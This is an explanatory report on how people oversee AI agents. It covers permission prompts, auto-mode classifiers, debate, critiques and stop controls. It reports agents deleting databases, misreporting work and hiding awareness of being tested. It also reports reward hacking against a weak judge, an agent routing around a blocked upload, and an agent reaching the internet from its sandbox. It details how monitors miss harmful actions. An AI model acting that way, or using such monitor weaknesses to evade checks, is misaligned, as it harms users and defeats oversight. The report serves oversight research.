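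Another shortcut was to skim the agent's summary, its explanations or the names of the functions it had written. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it offers little protection against an agent that misreports its own work. Some developers who lacked the knowledge to judge the work trusted the agent, or felt safer when two different agents agreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is a fair reason to use shortcuts of some kind, but interviews can't show how many errors people miss when they use each one.

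### Agents in a fly laboratory

Developers can run tests, but in scientific work a correct-looking result may be worthless if the method behind it was wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test whether agents can carry out ordinary analyses. The researchers were looking for failures, so they probably examined the agents' work more closely than most users would have time to. Samir Passi also co-wrote the interview study.

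In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the figures were close enough to the right ones to pass, and the researchers found the error only when they went back through the agent's steps. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent would probably have failed on the next set of data.

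Auditing an agent's log afterwards can find errors that a check of the results would miss, but it is slow. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer the question, and their log was 7,230 words long.

A supervisor monitoring an agent during a run needs something she can judge at a glance. Ryo used a graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. The researchers didn't watch their agents continuously, so this example shows what a useful warning sign might look like more than how well live monitoring works.

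The graph also doesn't show whether the labels describing the leg's movement are off by one frame. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this will attach every label to the wrong video frame. The lines on the graph will still alternate, and the program will report no fault.

Passi and Singh call the third practice steering, which means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much guidance to give. A short prompt left the agent to choose the method, which revealed its mistaken assumptions, while a long prompt supplied so much of the method that a correct result was weaker evidence of the agent's ability. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. A manager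 who writes instructions for every possible refund faces a similar choice, because at some point she is doing the work she meant to delegate.

### How an agent deleted a course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers courses in data and machine learning. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records how he lost its database when Claude Code ran destructive commands. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev describes the incident in enough detail to follow what he could see at each stage. The account is his own recollection, but he has little reason to invent it because he blames himself.

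Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes parts of a cloud system. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything listed there. He had a new laptop and wanted to set up a second website on the same infrastructure as the first.

| Stage | What Grigorev could see | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Claude Code's advice to keep the new site separate | Declined, to save money |
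| First run | A plan to create 100 items, when he expected five or six | Stopped the agent, which had already begun because he had switched off permission prompts |
| Clean-up | Deletions of the unwanted new items | Told the agent to spare the live site and show him a list first |
| Moving the old state file | Probably a line in the agent's log about unpacking an archive | Didn't notice that the live site's record was now in the working folder |
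| Last command | A proposal to run "destroy" instead of deleting items one by one | Agreed |
| Afterwards | A website that wouldn't load, then no database and no backups | Contacted Amazon, which hosted the site |

The live site was in danger only after the agent unpacked the old state file into the folder where it was working. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small, earlier mistake in setting up the new laptop. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform found an empty record and tried to build everything again. But that mistake only created unwanted items, and he noticed it.

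Deleting the database also deleted its backups, which Grigorev hadn't known would happen. Amazon had kept a hidden copy and took about 24 hours to make it available. Grigorev then restored the site.

Unlike anyone watching the PocketOS deletion, Grigorev had several opportunities to prevent the loss. The clearest warning was the plan for 100 items. He saw at once that the number was wrong, but the agent was already carrying out the plan. A permission prompt would have given him time to refuse.

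A prompt alone would have helped less with the last command, because he approved that one. He teaches Terraform, wanted to protect the site, and could have said no, but he didn't know that the record had changed. He couldn't have found out by rereading the command, which looks the same whether the record lists a few spare items or an entire business's infrastructure. A list of what the command was about to delete, like the one he had asked for during the clean-up, would have included the live database.

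## Can people supervise work they could not do themselves?

Grigorev would have understood a list of what his agent was about to delete. Other supervisors can see all of an AI system's work and still not know whether it is right. They lack the knowledge that oversight requires, called epistemic access, so showing them more of the work won't help.

AI systems now outperform specialists on many tasks. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, reports that experts with PhDs correctly answer about 65% of the questions on GPQA, a doctoral-level test in physics, chemistry and biology, while the leading model answers about 94% correctly. An expert could check the model by answering every question herself and overruling it whenever they disagree. If the two made their mistakes independently, then in 100 questions she would fix about 4 of the model's errors and replace about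 33 of its correct answers with wrong ones. In practice the same questions are probably hard for both, so she would fix even fewer errors.

### Checking and doing

The main argument that people can supervise work they could not do is that checking work is often easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute. The World Economic Forum article argues instead that once overseers can't do the work unaided, "oversight stops being a safeguard and becomes a signature". Which view is right depends on the kind of work being supervised.

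Mathematical proofs are the best case for the reply. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, they spent 880,000 hours on it, which would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work. Nobody has to review all that work, because a computer has checked the proof. The program it used, called a proof checker, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic, so a confident tone or an elegant style does not affect the result.

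People still have to read the statement that the computer checked. OpenAI's proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The checker would not have warned a reader who mistakenly thought the proof also covered a fluid with no outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of that case only in November, as Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. Checking can show that a proof is valid, but not how anyone found it. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

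Tests do something similar for computer programs, but they leave gaps. A shop manager who can't program still knows that a customer whose parcel came six days late should get the shipping fee back, and she can run the program on that case to see whether it grants the refund. But she can't run it on every case, since even a program that takes only two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) possible inputs. Writing good tests is hard for specialists too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a collection of programming problems whose makers had added new tests so that fewer wrong programs would be accepted and fewer right ones rejected.

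A strategic recommendation gives a supervisor much less to check. Suppose an AI system advises the retailer to close its shops and sell only online. The manager can confirm the rents and sales figures it cites, but she may need five years to find out whether the advice was good. Even then, she will see only the results of the choice she made, and a recession or a rival's bankruptcy could make those results a misleading measure of the advice.

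A track record won't help her much either. She would need about 37 results to distinguish, by the usual statistical standards, an adviser who is right 70% of the time from one who is right half the time. At one such decision a year, collecting them would take almost four decades, and the retailer would have replaced the model many times by then. The World Economic Forum article is more convincing about this kind of work, because the manager has little to rely on before the decision except her own judgement, which weakens if she stops using it.

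### Critiques

"Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Many proposed methods use AI to help people judge AI. The simplest form of this help is a critique, in which a model lists possible flaws in an answer. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), both cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and in code, although the models sometimes invented problems.

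Elasky and colleagues studied when critiques help AI models judge a stronger model's work. The stronger model attempted 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, another copy of it wrote a critique agreeing or disagreeing with each solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. Critiques made the judges more accurate in three of the five pairings of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument did not measurably improve accuracy.

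In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Once those judges had a critique to read, they also did much less checking of their own and relied on the critique as evidence instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the judges weren't people. But an employer could ask whether the critic judges better than its own reviewers do, and whether those reviewers check the critic's claims.

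People may also be worse than AI at checking work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid online raters to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. The raters did better than the fact-checker only on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Using a majority vote of people for those sentences and the AI's judgment for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

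The researchers then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on these doubtful sentences. When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were accurate 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, the same display made raters significantly less accurate than those without help. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence gained less when the fact-checker was right (79.3%) but were no less accurate when it was wrong. With this kind of help, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy.

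The benefit didn't last into a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time without help. Showing them the evidence no longer significantly changed their accuracy, and the full display, which included the fact-checker's stated confidence, lowered it. Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance has to change as the people using it improve.

### Debate before a human judge

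In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who may know less than either. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so the judge would hear about flaws she could not have found herself.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments on debate, which gave mixed results. Short debates didn't make people more accurate on questions about a text. Debate did help in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. A supervisor who can see all of an agent's work but doesn't understand it is closer to that last situation.

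Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them were likely to know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each person chose between two statements, then chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or consulting a single copy that argued for one statement, which could be the false one. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. They also tested AI judges, and the table shows results for three that received no such belief.

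| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The small fall in accuracy with one adviser and Claude's fall after debate could both be due to chance. The improvement among people was statistically significant, but a coin toss would get 50%, and the people who read a debate started ten points below those who consulted an adviser, so they had more room to improve. All three AI judges were more accurate before any debate than people were after one. The experiment supports debate as a way to correct people's mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't show that people make good judges of difficult questions.

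Combining several people's votes raised accuracy further, but letting them discuss the debate first did not. People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right. After a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made up about a quarter of the judges.

The poor result with one adviser matters because most people use AI this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a person with a single adviser. In an earlier experiment it cites, many judges went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. However, experimenters often make advisers defend false answers half the time, whereas ordinary chatbots are wrong less often than that on most subjects.

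Adding an opponent doesn't guarantee honesty, because the opponent can mislead the judge too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The model learned to get wrong solutions accepted. When the researchers also trained it to act as a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. In early trials, though, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limiting objections to at most 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a real flaw.

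Kenton and colleagues could detect these tricks because they had the correct answers. They expect debate to be most useful where no answer key exists, as in open-ended research, but a supervisor would also find it hardest there to notice that the debaters were misleading her.

### Splitting a task into parts

Another approach is to divide a judgement that is too hard for a person into smaller ones she can make. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* tested a version of this on debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. When a person sued for a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. Court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements against some 55 pages of documents. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

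*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) divided the decision on a default judgment into seven requirements and each requirement into narrow questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. An AI assistant answered each question and quoted the passage it relied on. The researchers trained 66 law students and gave the assistant to a randomly chosen group. Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and worked about 26% faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few they might have avoided without it.

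Both groups answered the same list of questions, so the experiment shows the value of the assistant's cited answers but not the value of dividing the task. The students could also have done the work without AI, given enough time. The gains were largest when the answer was somewhere in many pages of evidence, because searching for a date takes far longer than confirming it in a highlighted quotation.

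Small mistakes also add up when someone has to get every part right. If mistakes on the seven requirements were independent, students with the assistant would judge all seven correctly in about 63% of cases, and those without it in about 42%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore counts two ways each check can fail. The check may pass a false claim, or the person may carry it out incorrectly.

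A default judgment is easy to divide into parts because the law lists the requirements and all of them must hold. The retailer's manager has no such list for combining a correct rent figure, a plausible sales forecast and a guess about competitors into a decision about closing her shops. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests finding the parts that matter by having AI models work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. Two models that disagree about the shops might find that their disagreement depends on whether regular customers would order online. The manager could then close one shop and see what its customers do, which would take months instead of years.

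### Judging how a model reached its answer

A supervisor who can't judge a model's answer might try to judge the process behind it by reading the model's written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming a less dependable record of that process.

Researchers are also developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, one such tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The tool's training rewards descriptions from which another model can reconstruct the activity, but doesn't directly reward accuracy. Anthropic now uses such tools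 in its monitoring, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, considers them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

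## Which actions should wait for a person, and which can an automated check decide?

A supervisor's attention runs out even when she understands everything an agent does. Each permission prompt uses some of it up, so a company that deploys an agent has to decide which actions are worth asking about. Asking pays when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

Here *p* is the probability that the action causes harm, *L* is the loss if it does, *c* is the supervisor's catch rate and *k* is the cost of asking her. The left side is the average loss that one prompt prevents.

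Suppose each approval prompt costs 50 cents of an employee's time. If one voucher in 100 is wrong and a wrong one costs the retailer five dollars, even an employee who caught every error would save only five cents per prompt, so the agent should issue vouchers without asking. But the agent should ask before running a command with a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying a database worth two million dollars, because an employee who caught only 17% of the destructive commands would still save 3.40 dollars per prompt.

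### A session with 200 actions

The next example uses invented costs and the catch rates from Anthropic's test of permission prompts, about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. An agent takes 200 actions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss. The expected loss is $5 per action, or $1,000 for the session. Each review again costs 50 cents.

If the agent asks every time, the first 50 prompts prevent 50 × 5 × 0.17, or 42.50 dollars of loss. The other 150 prevent 150 × 5 × 0.05, or 37.50 dollars. In total, the 200 prompts prevent 80 dollars of loss and cost 100 dollars.

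The risk is rarely spread so evenly. Suppose ten of the 200 actions carry 80% of it and can come at any point in the session. The table compares four ways of using the supervisor's time.

| The agent asks about | Cost of asking | Loss prevented on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 actions | $100 | $80 |
| The first 50 actions | $25 | $42.50 |
| Ten actions picked at random | $5 | $8.50 |
| The ten riskiest actions | $5 | $136 |

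Each of the other 190 actions has an expected loss of about $1.05. At a catch rate of 17%, asking a person to approve one would save about 18 cents on average, so the agent should not ask.

The example's most important assumption is that somebody can identify the risky actions beforehand. Ten prompts prevent 16 times as much loss when used for those actions as when used for random ones. Grigorev's agent asked about the command that deleted his course platform, but he couldn't tell from the prompt or from what he knew that this command was now the dangerous one.

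The example also assumes that the catch rate depends only on how many prompts came before. A supervisor who gets ten prompts a day may read them more carefully than one who gets 200. People in Yan's experiment answered 18 prompts and refused about 60% of the actions that went too far. At that rate, the ten prompts would prevent 480 dollars of loss. But careful reading takes longer, so each review would cost more than 50 cents.

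The simple rule leaves out the cost of false alarms. If the supervisor wrongly refuses 3% of harmless actions and each refusal causes ten dollars' worth of delay, every prompt costs another 30 cents. The first 50 prompts would then save 85 cents per prompt and cost 80. The rule also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain small loss. If losing a single database would bankrupt a firm, the firm should require approval more often than the rule implies.

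Even the best row of the table leaves an expected loss of 864 dollars. The company can reduce it further only by making harm less likely, making it cheaper to repair, or finding a check that catches more than 17%.

### Sorting actions by risk

Companies can't look up the probability that a command will do harm, so they sort actions by features that are easier to recognise, such as whether they are reversible, how many people or systems they affect, and how sensitive the data is. Singapore's guidance on agents takes this approach when it recommends human approval at significant checkpoints.

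In Claude Code's "auto mode", an automated check replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic divides the agent's actions into three tiers. The agent may search and read files freely, because this changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because programmers keep earlier versions to compare with the new ones. Most other actions go to the check, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

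The check starts from more than 20 rules about what to block. They cover destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security, relying on unfamiliar code or services, skipping review, and interfering with other people's work. Most of these harms are hard to reverse or affect someone other than the user.

A command's name is often not enough to tell whether it is safe. The same command can send code to a team's private storage, which is routine, or to a public site, which is a leak. Discarding recent changes does no harm if the programmer has saved them elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the check now receives information about whether the destination is public and whether the command would discard unsaved work.

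The refund agent can look up an order without approval. An automated check can decide on an 84-dollar refund to the card used for the order, because the refund can do only limited damage and a fixed rule can compare the amount with the price. A change to the account that receives refunds should wait for a person, because it could misdirect hundreds of payments. An email to every customer should also wait, because nobody can take it back.

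Some companies already treat messages this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes a manager at the health technology company Garner Health who configured the check not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro lets auto mode handle all his own coding but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.

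Sorting actions one at a time can miss a danger that builds up gradually. Three hundred mistaken refunds of $84 add up to $25,200, though none looks alarming on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the general point that every step of a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would have refused.

### Approving a plan instead of its steps

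With plan approval, a supervisor judges the whole sequence of actions, and only once. In the example with 200 actions, suppose a quarter of the 1,000 dollars of expected loss comes from bad decisions that are visible in the plan. A supervisor who spends five dollars' worth of time on the plan and catches a third of those decisions prevents about 83 dollars of loss. That is slightly more than she would prevent by answering all 200 prompts, at a twentieth of the cost. These figures are also invented, and the result depends on how much of the danger is visible in the plan.

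Approving a plan can make later mistakes more dangerous if the agent or an automated check treats the approval as permission for everything that follows. Anthropic found a related weakness in its own check. In most of the harmful actions it let through, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

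A useful plan therefore lists the irreversible steps. The manager can approve the other steps all at once and have the agent ask again before each irreversible one and before any departure from the plan. She then gets few prompts and knows roughly when to expect them, so an unexpected one stands out.

Software can also compare the agent's progress with what the user wanted. OpenAI built a monitor that reviews a whole run as it develops and can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. The company replayed a small number of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. This comparison is only rough, because the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

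### Limits and undo

A limit on what an agent can do works as well on the two-hundredth action as on the first. If payment software is set to block any refund above 200 dollars, it does so however tired the employee is and however persuasive the agent's explanation is. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous deletion commands outright, according to Vorwerck, and the payroll software company Gusto routes its agents' connections to other tools through a system that restricts their permissions. At both companies, the automated check decides only on actions that these limits allow.

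The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts on his blog that auto mode works better than constant prompts, but he still wants to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Many useful tasks need that access. An agent can't pay refunds, for example, unless it can reach the payment system. Anthropic says that isolated environments, or "sandboxes", are safe but laborious to maintain because someone has to configure each new ability, and that any network connection weakens the isolation.

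Making actions reversible reduces the loss when one is wrong. The retailer could hold each refund for a day before paying it, or move deleted records to a folder that it empties a month later. If it could recover 90% of every loss in the session of 200 actions, the average action would have an expected loss of 50 cents instead of five dollars. Asking a person about it would then save less than nine cents, and only the ten riskiest actions would still be worth asking about.

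The agent must not be able to destroy both the data and the means of recovering it. PocketOS and Grigorev each lost their backups in the same deletion as their databases. Undo also doesn't help with a leak, because a company can remove a customer list from a public site but can't delete the copies other people have made.

### Stop controls

A stop control prevents harm only if someone notices the problem and decides to act, and the response works before the damage is complete. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which the response failed. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a closed training environment. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued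 until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes several layers of protection, including closed environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains the central stop system, which connects all the work that models do on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the stop system fails, model output also stops, so a fault may interrupt harmless work but can't leave a dangerous run without a working stop. Training now takes place without internet access, and a job ends automatically if monitoring detects a connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

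The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to stop the model. In the September incident, a faster stop would have saved more than two hours, but not the 12 minutes before the alert. Some actions are too quick for any stop control. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. In another incident, a developer alleged a deletion rate of 460 files a second, at which an agent would delete about 16,000 files in 35 seconds. A central halt works best against harm that grows over minutes or hours, such as an agent that keeps sending data outside or repeats a mistaken payment.

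OpenAI controls the computers on which it trains its models, but once a company has released a model, stopping it everywhere is harder. Stan cites a Bloomberg report in which experts say that large models run in data centres around the world, that these are designed to keep working when one part fails, and that the developer may not control all of them. A retailer can stop its refund agent more easily, by withdrawing its access to the payment system, but should still find out what happens to half-finished work. If the agent stops after paying a refund but before recording it, the employee who takes over may pay the customer again.

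### How an automated check handles an action

An agent at Anthropic couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Anthropic has described auto mode in enough detail to trace how it handles such a request.

When the agent proposes the action, fixed rules let it through at once if it belongs to one of the harmless tiers or if the user has given standing permission for that narrow kind of command. Auto mode sets aside standing permissions broad enough to let almost any command run. An upload to an outside site meets neither condition, so it goes to the check, another Claude model instructed to judge the action's real effect.

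The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, since an outsider may have planted instructions in them. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. When Anthropic let the checking model read the agent's words and the results of its actions, the model was worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request. But without that information, if an agent cancels a job the user never named, the model can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or guessed.

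The check has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second stage runs only if the first flags the action. The model then reasons in writing, comparing the action with the rules for blocking, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.

The second stage reduces false alarms but lets more unauthorised actions through. By itself, the first stage missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and objected to 8.5% of ordinary actions. With both stages, the check missed 17% and objected to 0.4%, as given earlier. In a session of 200 ordinary actions, the first stage alone would raise 17 false alarms, while both stages together would raise about one. Anthropic had only 52 unauthorised actions to test, so the true miss rate of the two-stage check could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

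When the automated check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task without working around the refusal. It usually finds one without involving the user. A false alarm therefore tends to result in one more attempt by the agent instead of taking a minute of a person's time, so the check can cover far more actions than a person could. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside, are blocked even if the user asks for them. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command manually.

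If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops relying on the agent to find another way and goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, as in an automated overnight job, it ends the run. The user gets the final decision, but she may have paid no attention for hours and has to judge a run in which something has repeatedly gone wrong. Bainbridge's plant operators faced the same problem when an alarm sounded after a long quiet shift.

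### What happened in real sessions

The best evidence from ordinary use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of those with auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Serious harm, such as deleting records from a live database, meant a score of at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity tested. The sessions came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data.

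These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Even the comparison may mislead if the safety systems flag the two kinds of session differently. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 20 in each group involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, matching the published gap even though both methods were equally safe.

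The comparison could also be biased against auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions under auto mode as under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, each session has more opportunities for harm, and comparing harm per action would favour auto mode more than comparing harm per session. A fairer test would randomly assign users to the two modes and examine a sample of all their sessions.

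Counts of blocked actions are weaker evidence. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block, which Vorwerck presents as a sign that the check is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

Outside testers have also tried to defeat the check. The safety organisation Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen auto mode. The share of attacks that the check missed then fell from 12% to 7%, counting some attacks that Anthropic never saw. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts to use planted instructions to hijack three Claude models in auto mode failed. That result is only weak evidence that the check works, because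 just 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it.

### Harmful actions that still pass

Willison's first objection is that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would have passed the automated check. The reply that people let through far more applies only to those who would otherwise approve almost everything. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. In Vorwerck's account, a cloud engineer at Gusto says that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," and he still checks every step by hand when an agent works on live systems.

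A safer check can also increase total harm if people respond by giving agents more to do. In the session of 200 actions, a supervisor who answers every prompt stops 8% of the expected loss, leaving 92%. A check that misses 17% leaves less than a fifth as much. But if the retailer then runs more than about five and a half times as many sessions, its total losses will be higher than before. The retailer may still be better off because it gets five times as much work done, but customers who receive wrong refunds or lose their data don't share all of that benefit.

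### Shared blind spots

In auto mode, one Claude model checks another's actions. If both have learned the same mistaken idea about what a command does, the checker won't catch the error. Hiding the agent's explanations from the checker keeps the agent from persuading it, but doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

The 17% miss rate already reflects some shared errors, because Anthropic measured it on actions its agents had actually attempted. However, an employee had refused each of those 52 actions or a later review had flagged it, so the test would seldom include a mistake that employees, reviewers and AI models all tend to miss. The comparison of real sessions has a similar weakness, because an AI model graded the harm. If that model misses the same dangers as the checking model, auto mode will look safer than it is.

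A company could use a checking model from another developer, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. Fixed limits are a more dependable supplement, because a 200-dollar cap doesn't rely on any model's understanding. People can also supply knowledge that neither model has. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only six commands that the check missed, but anyone who read those commands could see they were dangerous. A manager who knows that an order belongs to a customer in a legal dispute may stop a refund that looks ordinary to a model. Willison asks for more independent confirmation of the check's results, and tests with errors of this kind would be especially informative.

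### Who writes the rules

Users who answer permission prompts decide for themselves what counts as acceptable. In auto mode, Anthropic writes the instructions for judging what an action does and whether the user has authorised it, and every user gets the same instructions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents stopping less often, because they then get more use. It reports that programmers at its business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

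Users keep some control. They can read the default rules, set which systems the check trusts, block more actions and allow exceptions. An organisation's administrators can choose another mode or switch auto mode off for everyone. Defenders can also argue that a person who approves 97% of prompts wasn't exercising much control before. But people often leave default settings alone, so for many users the vendor's judgement will determine what the check allows.

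The evidence for that judgement also comes from programming. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but the data it published in August covered only Claude Code. People who use agents for other purposes may see fewer prompts and read them more carefully, so the data may be too favourable to the automated check.

General safety rules also leave out most of what a particular business cares about. Auto mode's defaults cover deleted files and leaked passwords, but not whether a customer whose parcel arrived six days late should get a refund or a voucher. A retailer that wants an automated check to decide such cases has to write that policy itself, then test the check on complaints for which it already knows the right answer.

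## What helps supervisors catch errors, and how can their success be measured?

A retailer can test both an automated check and its employees on old complaints with known answers. Testing the employees is useful because several popular ways of helping supervisors make them faster or more confident without helping them catch more errors.

### Displays of what the agent did

Agents usually present their work as a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for a person.

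To see how people cope with the ordinary display, the researchers had them run several jobs at once. In one job, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a "specification", which listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The tasks differed between summaries, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent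 visited the right website but not that it misread the page.

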